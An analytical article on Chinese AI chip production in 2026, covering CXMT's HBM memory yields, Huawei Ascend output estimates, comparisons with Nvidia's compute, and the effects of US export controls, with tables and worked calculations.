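CXMT has made some technical progress. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* described small-scale production of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200. In late October, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that CXMT would start production even though as little as 20 percent of its output was usable (*China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts the usable share at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One source said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. EconoTimes' *CXMT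 Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) reported that limited production was under way by 7 December.

CXMT's customers have few alternatives, so it can start selling a product even while it has to throw away or rework most of the units it makes, which companies don't normally do. Huawei raised the quoted price of the 950DT card by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Reuters attributed the increase to the cost of memory.

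Huawei says it has its own memory for the Ascend 950 series, with HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and the faster HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. It hasn't disclosed where or how they are made, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026), but Tom's Hardware named CXMT as Huawei's partner in developing them. Huawei describes both as HBM. Epoch AI doubts this for HiBL, because a purported picture of the 950PR shows the memory too far from the processor dies. At the end of November, Downing (2026) wrote in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. So either the HiZQ memory comes from small production runs in China, or some of it consists of foreign parts under a Huawei name.

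Huawei's plans for its next chip suggest that foreign memory is still important. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked possible buyers of the Ascend 960DT to bring their own HBM. The date appears to be wrong, because *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) had already summarised the story, which came from The Information, on 4 November. According to Stan, Huawei told some customers that the 960DT would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which neither company may sell to China, and asked some of them to find it themselves. The sources were anonymous. SK Hynix said that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

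The published specifications fit that account. The 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Eight of the 12-layer HBM3E stacks that the Korean companies sell would provide almost exactly that. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a single stack, the memory for one 960DT would cost about $32,000, nearly as much as Huawei was quoting for a whole 950DT card.

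### What China could make at late-2026 rates

Huawei will probably have used up its foreign stockpile by the end of 2026, so its output of chips with HBM will depend on Chinese memory and whatever it can smuggle. The table shows a full year's output of the 950DT at late-2026 rates, calculated using the formula with Chinese memory alone.

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC wafers for Ascend, per month | 6,000 | 20,000 |
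| Processor dies per wafer | 143 | 143 |
| Processor yield | 20% | 40% |
| **Chips that the processor dies allow, per year** | **1.0 million** | **6.9 million** |
| CXMT wafers for HBM, per month | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Eight-layer stacks per wafer before losses | 72 | 72 |
| Memory yield | 20% | 30% |
| Huawei's share of the stacks | 75% | 75% |
| **Chips that the memory allows, per year** | **490,000** | **1.5 million** |
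| **Finished 950DTs after packaging losses, per year** | **390,000** | **1.2 million** |

The low case assumes that Ascend gets 6,000 wafers a month, a tenth of SMIC's estimated total. The high case assumes 20,000, the most that Patel and colleagues thought it would need. For memory, the high case uses a later SemiAnalysis estimate. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) expected CXMT to devote about 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of the year. The low case halves that, because Downing found no volume production in late November. Both cases assume that CXMT's memory dies are about as large as foreign ones. If they are larger, each wafer yields fewer stacks and both results are too high.

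Memory limits output in both cases. Processors would be the limit only if Huawei had the low case's processor supply and the high case's memory supply, in which case SMIC's production would limit output to about 820,000 chips. That combination is unlikely because Huawei would already need more dies than the low case supplies to make the 1.07 million Ascend 950s of both kinds that Epoch AI estimates for 2026.

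Even the low case is well above the 240,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese HBM in 2026. CXMT began the year with capacity for about 5,000 HBM wafers a month, and Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, so most of the capacity added during the year came too late to count towards the 2026 estimate. Without adjustments for the low starting capacity and the five-month delay, the estimate would be about four times as high, or 960,000, which is within the table's range. Domestic memory could therefore support several times as many chips in 2027 as in 2026, even if CXMT's yields barely improve.

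Huawei can also put spare processor dies into more 950PRs. It would have enough left for about 430,000 a year in the low case and more than 4 million in the high case, if it could sell that many chips with slow memory. The HBM shortage therefore limits the total number of Ascends less than it limits the number that can do every kind of AI work.

### How much of the shortage comes from the controls

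The ban on selling HBM to China has probably had a larger and faster effect than the controls on the machines for making it. Chinese companies bought 13 million stacks while sales were legal, nearly nine times what Chinese factories seem to have made in 2026. They also pay several times as much on the grey market as buyers elsewhere, according to TrendForce. That difference is a better measure of the ban's effect than the past year's price rise, because HBM has become scarce and expensive everywhere.

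The estimate that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs assumes unlimited memory, but there was a global shortage. Making that many would have taken 40 million memory stacks in a year when Nvidia was also struggling to get enough. Without the ban, Huawei would have made far more chips than it did, but probably not 5 million.

The controls on chipmaking machines have worked less evenly. The lack of EUV has kept SMIC at 7-nanometre-class processes but has not stopped it from adding capacity there. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues noted that ASML could still sell China an older machine, the NXT:1980, which is good enough for 7-nanometre chips. They also found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American controls six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese companies time to order years' worth of equipment. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument,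 not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) identifies China's remaining weaknesses as lithography, advanced measuring equipment and the finest processes.

Memory makers can get around several of the restrictions too. They make a stack's vertical connections by etching holes and filling them with metal. American controls cover the etching machines from Lam Research of California, but Epoch AI lists Tokyo Electron's as uncontrolled. Chinese firms can't buy the best machines for bonding the layers of HBM3, but Patel and colleagues said that CXMT could run older ones more slowly without much effect on cost. However, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) lists restrictions on critical equipment among the obstacles to China's expansion.

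CXMT's low output of HBM also has commercial causes. Ordinary memory was so expensive in early 2026 that CXMT earned an operating margin of about 70 percent on sales that included almost no HBM. A wafer of ordinary memory provides more than three times as much storage as a wafer of HBM. Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing. They expect the government to push the company towards HBM anyway, because Chinese AI chips depend on it.

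Inexperience also limits CXMT's output. Wang and colleagues estimated that 35 percent of the memory dies it makes for HBM3 are usable and that 70 percent of those survive stacking, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. Even the market leaders have trouble with cracking and heat in their tallest stacks. CXMT would probably have struggled with HBM for a few years even if it could have bought any machine it wanted.

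### Whether the limits are loosening

There is more evidence than a year ago that China will overcome these limits. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, pointed to advances across the supply chain, including CXMT's mass production of a fifth generation of ordinary memory. Huawei has moved the 960DT up by nine months, to the first quarter of 2027. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) outlined how China might reach large volumes and reasonable yields without finer processes, by doubling SMIC's wafer capacity and packaging smaller dies together. The Ascend 950 is already packaged this way.

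These processor improvements don't help much while memory is the limit. The early 960DT makes the shortage worse because it appears to need eight stacks of memory where the 950DT needs four, so the same supply will make only half as many chips. Huawei is bringing the chip forward while asking customers to find the memory for it, which suggests that its designers are well ahead of its suppliers. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei acknowledged in September that supply couldn't keep up.

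The forecasts for memory are the better reason to expect change. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, which would raise its share of the world's HBM wafers from 1 percent in 2025 to 12 percent. If its yield also doubled to 50 percent, still well below SK Hynix's, CXMT would make more than six times as many stacks as at the rates expected for the end of 2026. Epoch AI has calculated a more optimistic case for 2030, in which China as a whole starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026.

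These capacity forecasts deserve some caution because output in 2026 seems to have fallen short of what SemiAnalysis expected. CXMT would also be expanding while moving to taller stacks, which are harder to make. But meeting the forecasts wouldn't require a scientific breakthrough. CXMT already has a very large ordinary memory business and could convert more of it to HBM if the government insisted. The shortage will probably be much less severe by the end of 2028, unless new controls slow the conversion.

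Huawei is also trying to design better memory. In February 2027 its researchers will present a custom HBM with a connection 4,096 bits wide, twice as wide as the current HBM4 standard, according to Peddie. Wang and colleagues think that custom memory from Huawei and CXMT could close the bandwidth gap with foreign products. More bandwidth from each stack would let Huawei use fewer stacks per chip, if those stacks also held enough data.

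The design bonds five layers together as whole wafers. This method suits China because Epoch AI lists the bonding machines as free of export controls and Chinese packaging companies are strong. But the manufacturer can't remove faulty dies before bonding the layers, so a stack works only if all five of its dies do. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer work, 59 percent of the stacks will, and if only 70 percent work, 17 percent will. Spare circuits can rescue some faulty stacks, but a manufacturer with CXMT's current yields would struggle to use this method in volume. A conference paper can prove that a design works, but it provides little evidence of what the design would cost to manufacture.

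Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks processor dies to fit more transistors into the same area. It isn't due in an Ascend chip until 2030, and each chip will need more working dies. If Chinese memory output has grown as forecast by then, SMIC's wafer output may again limit the number of chips, and Huawei will be competing for those wafers with every other Chinese designer that has enough memory.

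## How China's chip output compares with Nvidia's

In December 2025, Moolenaar said the White House's comparison left out aggregate compute. McGuire calculated it that month and found that Huawei's total was about a twentieth of Nvidia's and that this share was falling. The result depends on how many chips Huawei makes, and published estimates for 2025 alone differ fourfold.

### Estimates of Huawei's output

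Several of the numbers come from people who knew Huawei's plans. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported the company's targets for 2026, and RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, later cited two insiders. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) summarised the market research firm IDC's count of shipments in the first half of 2026.

| Published | Source | Period | Estimate | What it counts |
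|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 | AI chips |
| 2025 | Press reports cited by McGuire | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | Planned AI chips |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Ascend chips shipped, including 653,000 910Cs |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg | 2026 | 600,000 | Planned 910Cs |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Planned dies for all Ascends |
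| December 2025 | White House assessment, as reported | 2026 | "A few million" | 910Cs |
| March 2026 | RTHK | 2026 | 750,000 | Planned shipments of the 950PR |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Finished Ascend chips |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Finished Ascend chips |
| October 2026 | IDC, in 凤凰网 | January–June 2026 | 572,000 | Chips shipped in China |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Bloomberg's 600,000 910Cs would use 1.2 million of the 1.6 million dies, leaving enough for at most 400,000 single-die chips. Reading 1.6 million dies as 1.6 million chips would therefore overstate the plan by at least 60 percent. Many of the chips in SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 contain dies from TSMC. The Commerce Department may have left those chips out if it was estimating what China could make by itself.

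Definitions don't explain the whole gap between the estimates. Bloomberg described the 600,000 as roughly double the 2025 level, which implies about 300,000 910Cs that year, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure. Later evidence favours the higher figure. IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2025, so by June Huawei had passed the Commerce Department's figure for the whole year.

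Huawei's revenue also suggests that its 2025 output was closer to 800,000 AI chips than 200,000. Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expected about $12 billion in 2026, according to Financial Times sources cited in Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). Reuters could not immediately confirm their account. The 2025 revenue works out to $37,500 per chip for 200,000 chips, which is nearly the price of Nvidia's much stronger B300, and to a far more plausible $9,400 or so for 800,000.

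McGuire favored the low estimates. He told ChinaTalk that Bloomberg's report validated the Commerce Department's estimate, and in his own article he attributed to SemiAnalysis a forecast of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. But in SemiAnalysis, Patel and colleagues had forecast 805,000 for that year, and estimated that Chinese memory alone could support 250,000 to 300,000 in 2026. McGuire may have confused the two years or had another SemiAnalysis estimate in mind. He also called 800,000 double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published its forecast of 805,000 three months earlier.

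The forecasts for 2026 differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about memory supply. Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million chips matches what Huawei itself expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Given IDC's figure of 572,000 for the first half, Huawei would need to make about 930,000 in the second half to reach that total. That is plausible, since the insiders said full-scale shipments of the 950PR would start only then.

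### Chip against chip

The next table compares the chips' specifications. The 910C figure is calculated from McGuire's statement that the chip has 80 percent of the H200's total processing performance (TPP), and the 960DT figure from the system that Huawei plans to build with it.

| Chip | On sale from | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 60,000 | 8 |
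| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 140,000 | 22 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,700 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Planned for early 2027 | 15,600 | 9.6 |

In a test by DeepSeek's researchers, the 910C delivered 60 percent of the H100's performance when running a model, three-quarters of what the data sheets would suggest. Training has gone worse. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The problem is at least partly software and may be shrinking. Bresnick notes that Zhipu has since released a model trained on Chinese chips.

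The Ascend 950 does less arithmetic than its predecessor, the 910C. McGuire saw this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling, and that TSMC had made most or even all of the earlier chips. Epoch AI's explanation, that Huawei chose smaller dies because more of them would work, fits that reading fairly well. But the 950 is better than the 910C in other ways. It directly supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that current AI models use, which the 910C's processor doesn't, and the DT version has faster memory. Huawei also added hardware that runs programs the way Nvidia's chips do. The insiders told RTHK that Chinese technology companies were much happier with the 950's CUDA compatibility and response speed than with those of earlier Ascends, and that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it.

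Huawei's 950DT is cheaper than Nvidia's B300, but not by enough to make up for its lower performance. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, which would give the two chips equal memory bandwidth per dollar. By late 2026, however, Huawei was quoting about $37,000, and at that price the B300 has nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar and about six times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. Chinese companies cannot legally buy a B300 for $40,000.

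Huawei's revised schedule matters more to McGuire's argument. He expected Huawei to have no chip better than the H200 until the last quarter of 2027. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported that Huawei now plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of that year, and has described a 4,096-chip system that does 8 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations a second. That is just under 2 × 10¹⁵ per chip, almost the same as the H200, and the 960DT's memory is twice as fast.

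McGuire also predicted that Nvidia's best chip would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027. Nvidia's Rubin is about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's 950, but only nine times as powerful as the 960DT. The denser versions of Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's next chip up, have reportedly been delayed to 2028. So if Huawei keeps to its schedule, McGuire's figure is nearly twice the real gap for most of 2027. It is unclear how many 960DTs Huawei can build, since it has asked customers to find the memory themselves.

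Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Huawei can put more silicon into each package to compensate, but Nvidia is doing that too.

### One machine against another

On paper, the White House's reported finding that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performs as well as Nvidia's NVL72 is about right.

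| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 with B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Total TPP | 4.9 million | 4.3 million |
| Total memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Link speed per chip, each way | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |

If every 910C falls short of its data sheet by as much as DeepSeek found, CloudMatrix's total drops to about 3.6 million, a sixth below the NVL72's. CloudMatrix also draws far more power, about 560 kilowatts by SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimate, which is nearly four times as much as an NVL72 with the earlier B200 chips. That would be a serious drawback in much of the United States but is less of one in China, which McGuire ranks as equal or superior to America in generating electricity.

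Huawei's newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which joins 8,192 chips, is harder to compare with Nvidia's systems. In both an NVL72 and a CloudMatrix, every chip can send data to any other at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do that with thousands of chips. It connects 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system, so data travelling between distant chips has to share busier links. The advertised speed of 1 terabyte a second is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and two distant chips may exchange data much more slowly. Programmers can reduce the problem by keeping most traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well this works.

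McGuire's argument doesn't depend on any of this. "What matters is how many racks can you make," he told ChinaTalk. He said that when he compared the two countries' hardware for the US government, the working assumption was that China could link its chips with no loss at all, so Huawei's success with CloudMatrix didn't surprise him.

In September 2026 Huawei said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs. If each has 384 chips, 1,000 systems contain 384,000, over a third of the 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025 and 2026. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 would fill about 82,000 racks of 72 chips, or 1,000 racks every four or five days. A CloudMatrix system may serve its customer well, but each one uses 384 chips from a small supply.

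### McGuire's calculation

McGuire used two sets of assumptions for Huawei, and the high case had twice as many chips as the median case. For Nvidia, he started from Jensen Huang's statement that the company would make four to five million AI chips in 2025, then assumed output would grow 50 percent a year. That was cautious, because Huang had said output was doubling.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
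| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's aggregate compute, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

He assumed that Huawei would make only 910Cs in 2025, equal numbers of 910Cs and 950s in 2026, and only 950s in 2027. Each new Nvidia chip would account for 20 percent of the company's production in its first year and 80 percent in its second. With the TPP figures given above, the high case for 2026 works out as follows:

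Huawei: (1 million × 12,700) + (1 million × 8,000) = 20.7 billion

Nvidia: (5.4 million × 60,000) + (1.35 million × 140,000) = 513 billion

20.7 ÷ 513 = 4.0 percent

That agrees with his summary. Later in the article, McGuire gives "about 5 percent" for a scenario in which Huawei makes millions of chips in 2026. He may have reused the 2025 result, but the choice of precision could also explain the figure. The B300 scores 60,000 with 4-bit arithmetic but only about 40,000 with 8-bit. Using the 8-bit score lowers Nvidia's total to 405 billion and raises Huawei's share to 5.1 percent.

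One of McGuire's caveats is that TPP leaves out the benefits of 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, so counting them would widen the American lead. But his fivefold gap between the best chips of 2025 makes sense only with the B300's 4-bit score, so he had already counted part of that benefit.

Two months before the article, McGuire estimated for ChinaTalk that Huawei would need 200 million chips to equal Nvidia in 2027. Making them would take about 11 million wafers, even if 30 percent of the dies and 75 percent of the packages worked. That is about 15 times SMIC's estimated 2026 capacity at 7 nanometres and below, which is about 720,000 wafers a year. McGuire assumed a 26-fold performance gap, which now looks much too large for 2027. With the ninefold gap between Rubin and the 960DT, Huawei would need about 70 million chips, still far more than Chinese factories could make.

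### The calculation with the 2026 figures

Epoch AI measures total compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same amount of arithmetic. Its September 2026 estimates for that year can replace McGuire's assumptions.

| 2026 | McGuire, high case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia chips | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | 1.3 million | 880,000 |
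| Nvidia's output in H100-equivalents | 32 million | 23 million |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's output | 4.0% | 3.8% |

McGuire's estimate of Huawei's share was almost exactly right, partly by luck. Huawei's and Nvidia's totals were both about 30 percent lower than in his high case, so the errors cancelled out. Huawei made more chips than in his median case, but more of them were the weaker 950s. Epoch AI also used 8-bit scores for most chips, which lowers Nvidia's total. Even at the extremes of its uncertainty, Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's share is no more than 6 percent.

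In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of the same research, Somala and Bye (2026) explain that Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with a seventh of the performance, which gives it roughly one twenty-fifth of the computing power. If the newer Ascends fall short of the performance on their data sheets by as much as the 910C did in DeepSeek's test, Huawei's real share is a little under 3 percent.

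Bresnick gave a much lower figure in June 2026, saying that Huawei's output would be less than 1 percent of its American competitors' computing capacity. He counted only the 750,000 newest chips, half of Epoch AI's total. Even those come to 380,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 percent of Nvidia's output. His figure would be right only if other American companies together made at least 15 million H100-equivalents.

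### Other chipmakers

McGuire compared only Huawei and Nvidia, and thought including other companies would make the American lead look larger. Based on the numbers available now, including them appears to make little difference.

IDC gave Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 7 percent of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent. The market was about two million chips, so those four companies shipped around 380,000, two-thirds as many as Huawei. Cambricon shipped only about 100,000, well behind the pace needed to meet its target of 500,000 for the year. Many of these chips are weaker than Huawei's. McGuire put Cambricon's best at 80 percent of an A100. If the average is about equal to an A100, the four companies add roughly a third to Huawei's computing power. Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei makes 80 percent of China's AI computing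 power implies that other Chinese companies add a quarter. Either way, the Chinese total is about 5 percent of Nvidia's.

Google's output alone offsets that. McGuire estimates that Google made about three million of its own AI chips in 2025, with 34 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's. If Google's output stayed at 34 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, China's chipmakers together produced just under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia and Google combined. Including AMD and Amazon would lower the share a little further.

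China also has many AI chips that its own companies didn't make. 凤凰网 reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier but still more than Huawei shipped. IDC didn't say which products these were, or whether they included advanced chips such as the B300. The computing power China has accumulated since 2022 is about a seventh of America's. That gap is far smaller than the one in production, largely because so much of China's stock came from Nvidia. The claim that Chinese rivals could supply the market is about replacing Nvidia's chips, so Huawei's own output is a better test of it than China's total stock.

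### Whether arithmetic is the right measure

TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, which often matters more than arithmetic for running a finished model, as McGuire acknowledged in an appendix. Huawei is closer to Nvidia on bandwidth. A 950DT has half the B300's memory bandwidth but only about a seventh of its arithmetic speed.

The bandwidth of Huawei's chips for 2026 can be added up from Epoch AI's estimates:

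| Chip | Number | Bandwidth each (TB/s) | Total (million TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 4 | 1.3 |
| **All** | **1.5 million** | | **3.9** |

Huawei's output has the combined bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply about 21 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's total is 5.4 percent of Nvidia's by bandwidth, compared with 3.8 percent by computing power. Nvidia's lead is about 19-fold by bandwidth and 26-fold by computing power. Epoch AI's published share for Huawei by bandwidth in 2026 is only 1.4 percent, because it counts only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and leaves out most of what Huawei made that year.

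A company that runs models for the public needs both arithmetic and bandwidth, so neither measure is ideal for it. It could use 950PRs to process prompts and 950DTs to generate answers, but Huawei has made far fewer 950DTs. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Nvidia's bandwidth advantage per chip would grow to four or even eight times. McGuire was right about 2026, since Nvidia's Rubin has 5.5 times the bandwidth of the 950DT. Rubin has 2.3 times the bandwidth of the 960DT.

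### From 2027 to 2030

Huawei's faster schedule could raise its share in 2027 above McGuire's 2 percent. Its share would be 4.4 percent in the extreme case where all four million chips in his high estimate were 960DTs and Nvidia made the ten million he assumed but had no Rubin Ultra to sell. But four million 960DTs would need about 32 million stacks of memory, roughly four times what CXMT could make in a year at the higher of the late-2026 rates worked out earlier.

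Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei is more pessimistic than McGuire's high case. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects its output to reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia's approaches 100 million. The forecast excludes any additional chips with slower memory, a type that made up half of Huawei's production in 2026, and any chips with smuggled HBM, so Huawei's output will probably be more than 1 percent of Nvidia's. Smuggling would have to be enormous to raise that share much, though. Ten times as much foreign HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers would cost more than $40 billion and raise its output to about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

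The gap comes mainly from memory in 2026, but almost equally from memory and computing power per gigabyte in the 2028 forecast. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together these make a gap of nearly 200-fold for chips with Chinese HBM. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to fall to 11-fold and its lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow to ninefold, which would leave a gap of about 100-fold. More memory would therefore help Huawei less in 2028 than now, unless its processors improve faster than planned.

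In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

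## Whether Huawei has chips to spare for the rest of the world

Huawei could supply buyers whom the United States refuses without matching Nvidia's output, but only if it has chips left over. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, says it doesn't. The supply argument assumes that it does, for Chinese companies and perhaps for customers abroad.

### What Eric Xu said

Xu answered reporters' questions during Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai in September 2026. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, published the answers on 6 October in *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026).

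He said that Ascend was far from meeting demand in China. When a reporter asked how Huawei would get Chinese developers to train models on its chips, he replied that supply would matter more than persuasion, and that Huawei was supplying as many chips as it could produce. The 950PR was on sale, but not yet in large numbers. Systems built from the 950DT, which Huawei intends mainly for training, were still in testing, and he expected them to ship in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. His remarks qualify Huawei's announcement, reported by TechNode the same month, that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use.

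Other reports support his account of the shortage. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had sold out there by late August. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a larger rise than Reuters reported. The price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, according to Reuters figures in a second Huxiu article. Memory has become more expensive for every chipmaker, so the price rises are weaker evidence of a shortage than the lack of stock.

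Xu's claim about market share is much less certain. He said Nvidia's share in China was hard to measure, but Ascend should already be ahead on the figures Huawei could collect. He gave no percentage or period and didn't say whether he was counting chips or money. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 still has Nvidia ahead. Both could be right if Huawei overtook Nvidia during the summer, or if Huawei's figures miss Nvidia chips that reached China unofficially.

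Asked when Huawei could supply chips steadily and in volume, Xu estimated that supply and demand would balance worldwide around 2029, and perhaps later in China. This was a guess about the whole industry, including makers of memory and optical parts, and he gave no production plan to support it. He also said that China's bottlenecks were basically the same as everyone else's, which leaves out the American ban on selling high-bandwidth memory to China.

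Xu said Huawei has no plan for a general expansion abroad and has supplied only very small quantities of chips, to a few countries that badly needed them. It puts Chinese customers first and serves foreign ones only if they can't buy elsewhere or insist on having an alternative. Xu's account of the shortage is fairly credible. He had a reason to stress it, because he was publicly urging Huawei's suppliers to expand faster, but telling foreign customers to expect very little doesn't help the government-backed campaign Huawei leads to sell Chinese AI technology abroad.

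### Why a large market share is compatible with a shortage

A company's market share is its portion of the chips that were sold, whether or not buyers wanted more. If a large rival has to leave the market, the remaining companies' shares rise even if they make no more chips than before. Here is an invented example:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese buyers want | 100 | 130 |
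| Chips that Nvidia sells them | 60 | 5 |
| Chips that Chinese makers sell them | 30 | 45 |
| Chinese makers' share of sales | 33% | 90% |
| Chips that buyers want but can't get | 10 | 80 |

Chinese makers increase their output by half and nearly triple their share, while the shortage grows eightfold.

TrendForce forecasts that domestic makers will capture 90 percent of the Chinese market, the same figure as in the example, according to Tom's Hardware's August 2026 article *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The forecast assumes that American controls and pressure from Beijing will keep pushing Nvidia and AMD out, and that Chinese manufacturing and packaging will keep improving. It can't show that the controls are pointless, because it depends partly on them. The two governments had even set contradictory rules, with Washington requiring Chinese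 customers to use their H200s inside China and Beijing telling its technology companies to use Nvidia chips mainly abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

According to the same August article, Chinese buyers received about 4 million AI chips in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and about 1.64 million from Chinese makers. TrendForce expected Chinese makers' shipments of high-end AI chips to grow by more than 83 percent in 2026. If they grew by 83 percent, to about 3 million, and made up 90 percent of the market, the whole market would be 3.3 million chips, about a sixth smaller than in 2025. To supply 90 percent of a market of 4 million chips, Chinese makers would have to increase shipments by 120 percent. These calculations assume that "high-end" covers the same chips as the 2025 count.

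The forecast also looks too high for 2026. Even if Nvidia had sold nothing in China after June, the 678,000 chips IDC counted in the first half would be 17 to 20 percent of a market of that size. Jensen Huang said in May that Nvidia's share was zero, and the investment bank Bernstein expected 8 percent for the year. These estimates probably differ so much because some leave out chips that Nvidia didn't officially sell to China.

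### How many chips Chinese companies want

Demand depends on price, but the largest buyers' budgets give some idea of it. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about 85 billion yuan on AI processors in 2026. That would buy 340,000 of Huawei's 950DT cards at the 250,000 yuan each that Huawei was quoting by September. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 320,000 950DTs in all of 2026. ByteDance will also buy other kinds of chips, but it is only one customer. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud computing and AI infrastructure. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less that year than it had planned because of the supply of AI chips. This is particularly good evidence of a shortage, since Tencent had the money to spend.

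Reported orders are large too. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year. Sources told Reuters that Iluvatar CoreX, a small Chinese chip designer, doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and gave up some that it had meant to use itself. TrendForce put Iluvatar's shipments to all customers in 2025 at only 49,000. ByteDance would have less reason to rely on such a small supplier if it could get all the chips it wanted from Huawei or Nvidia.

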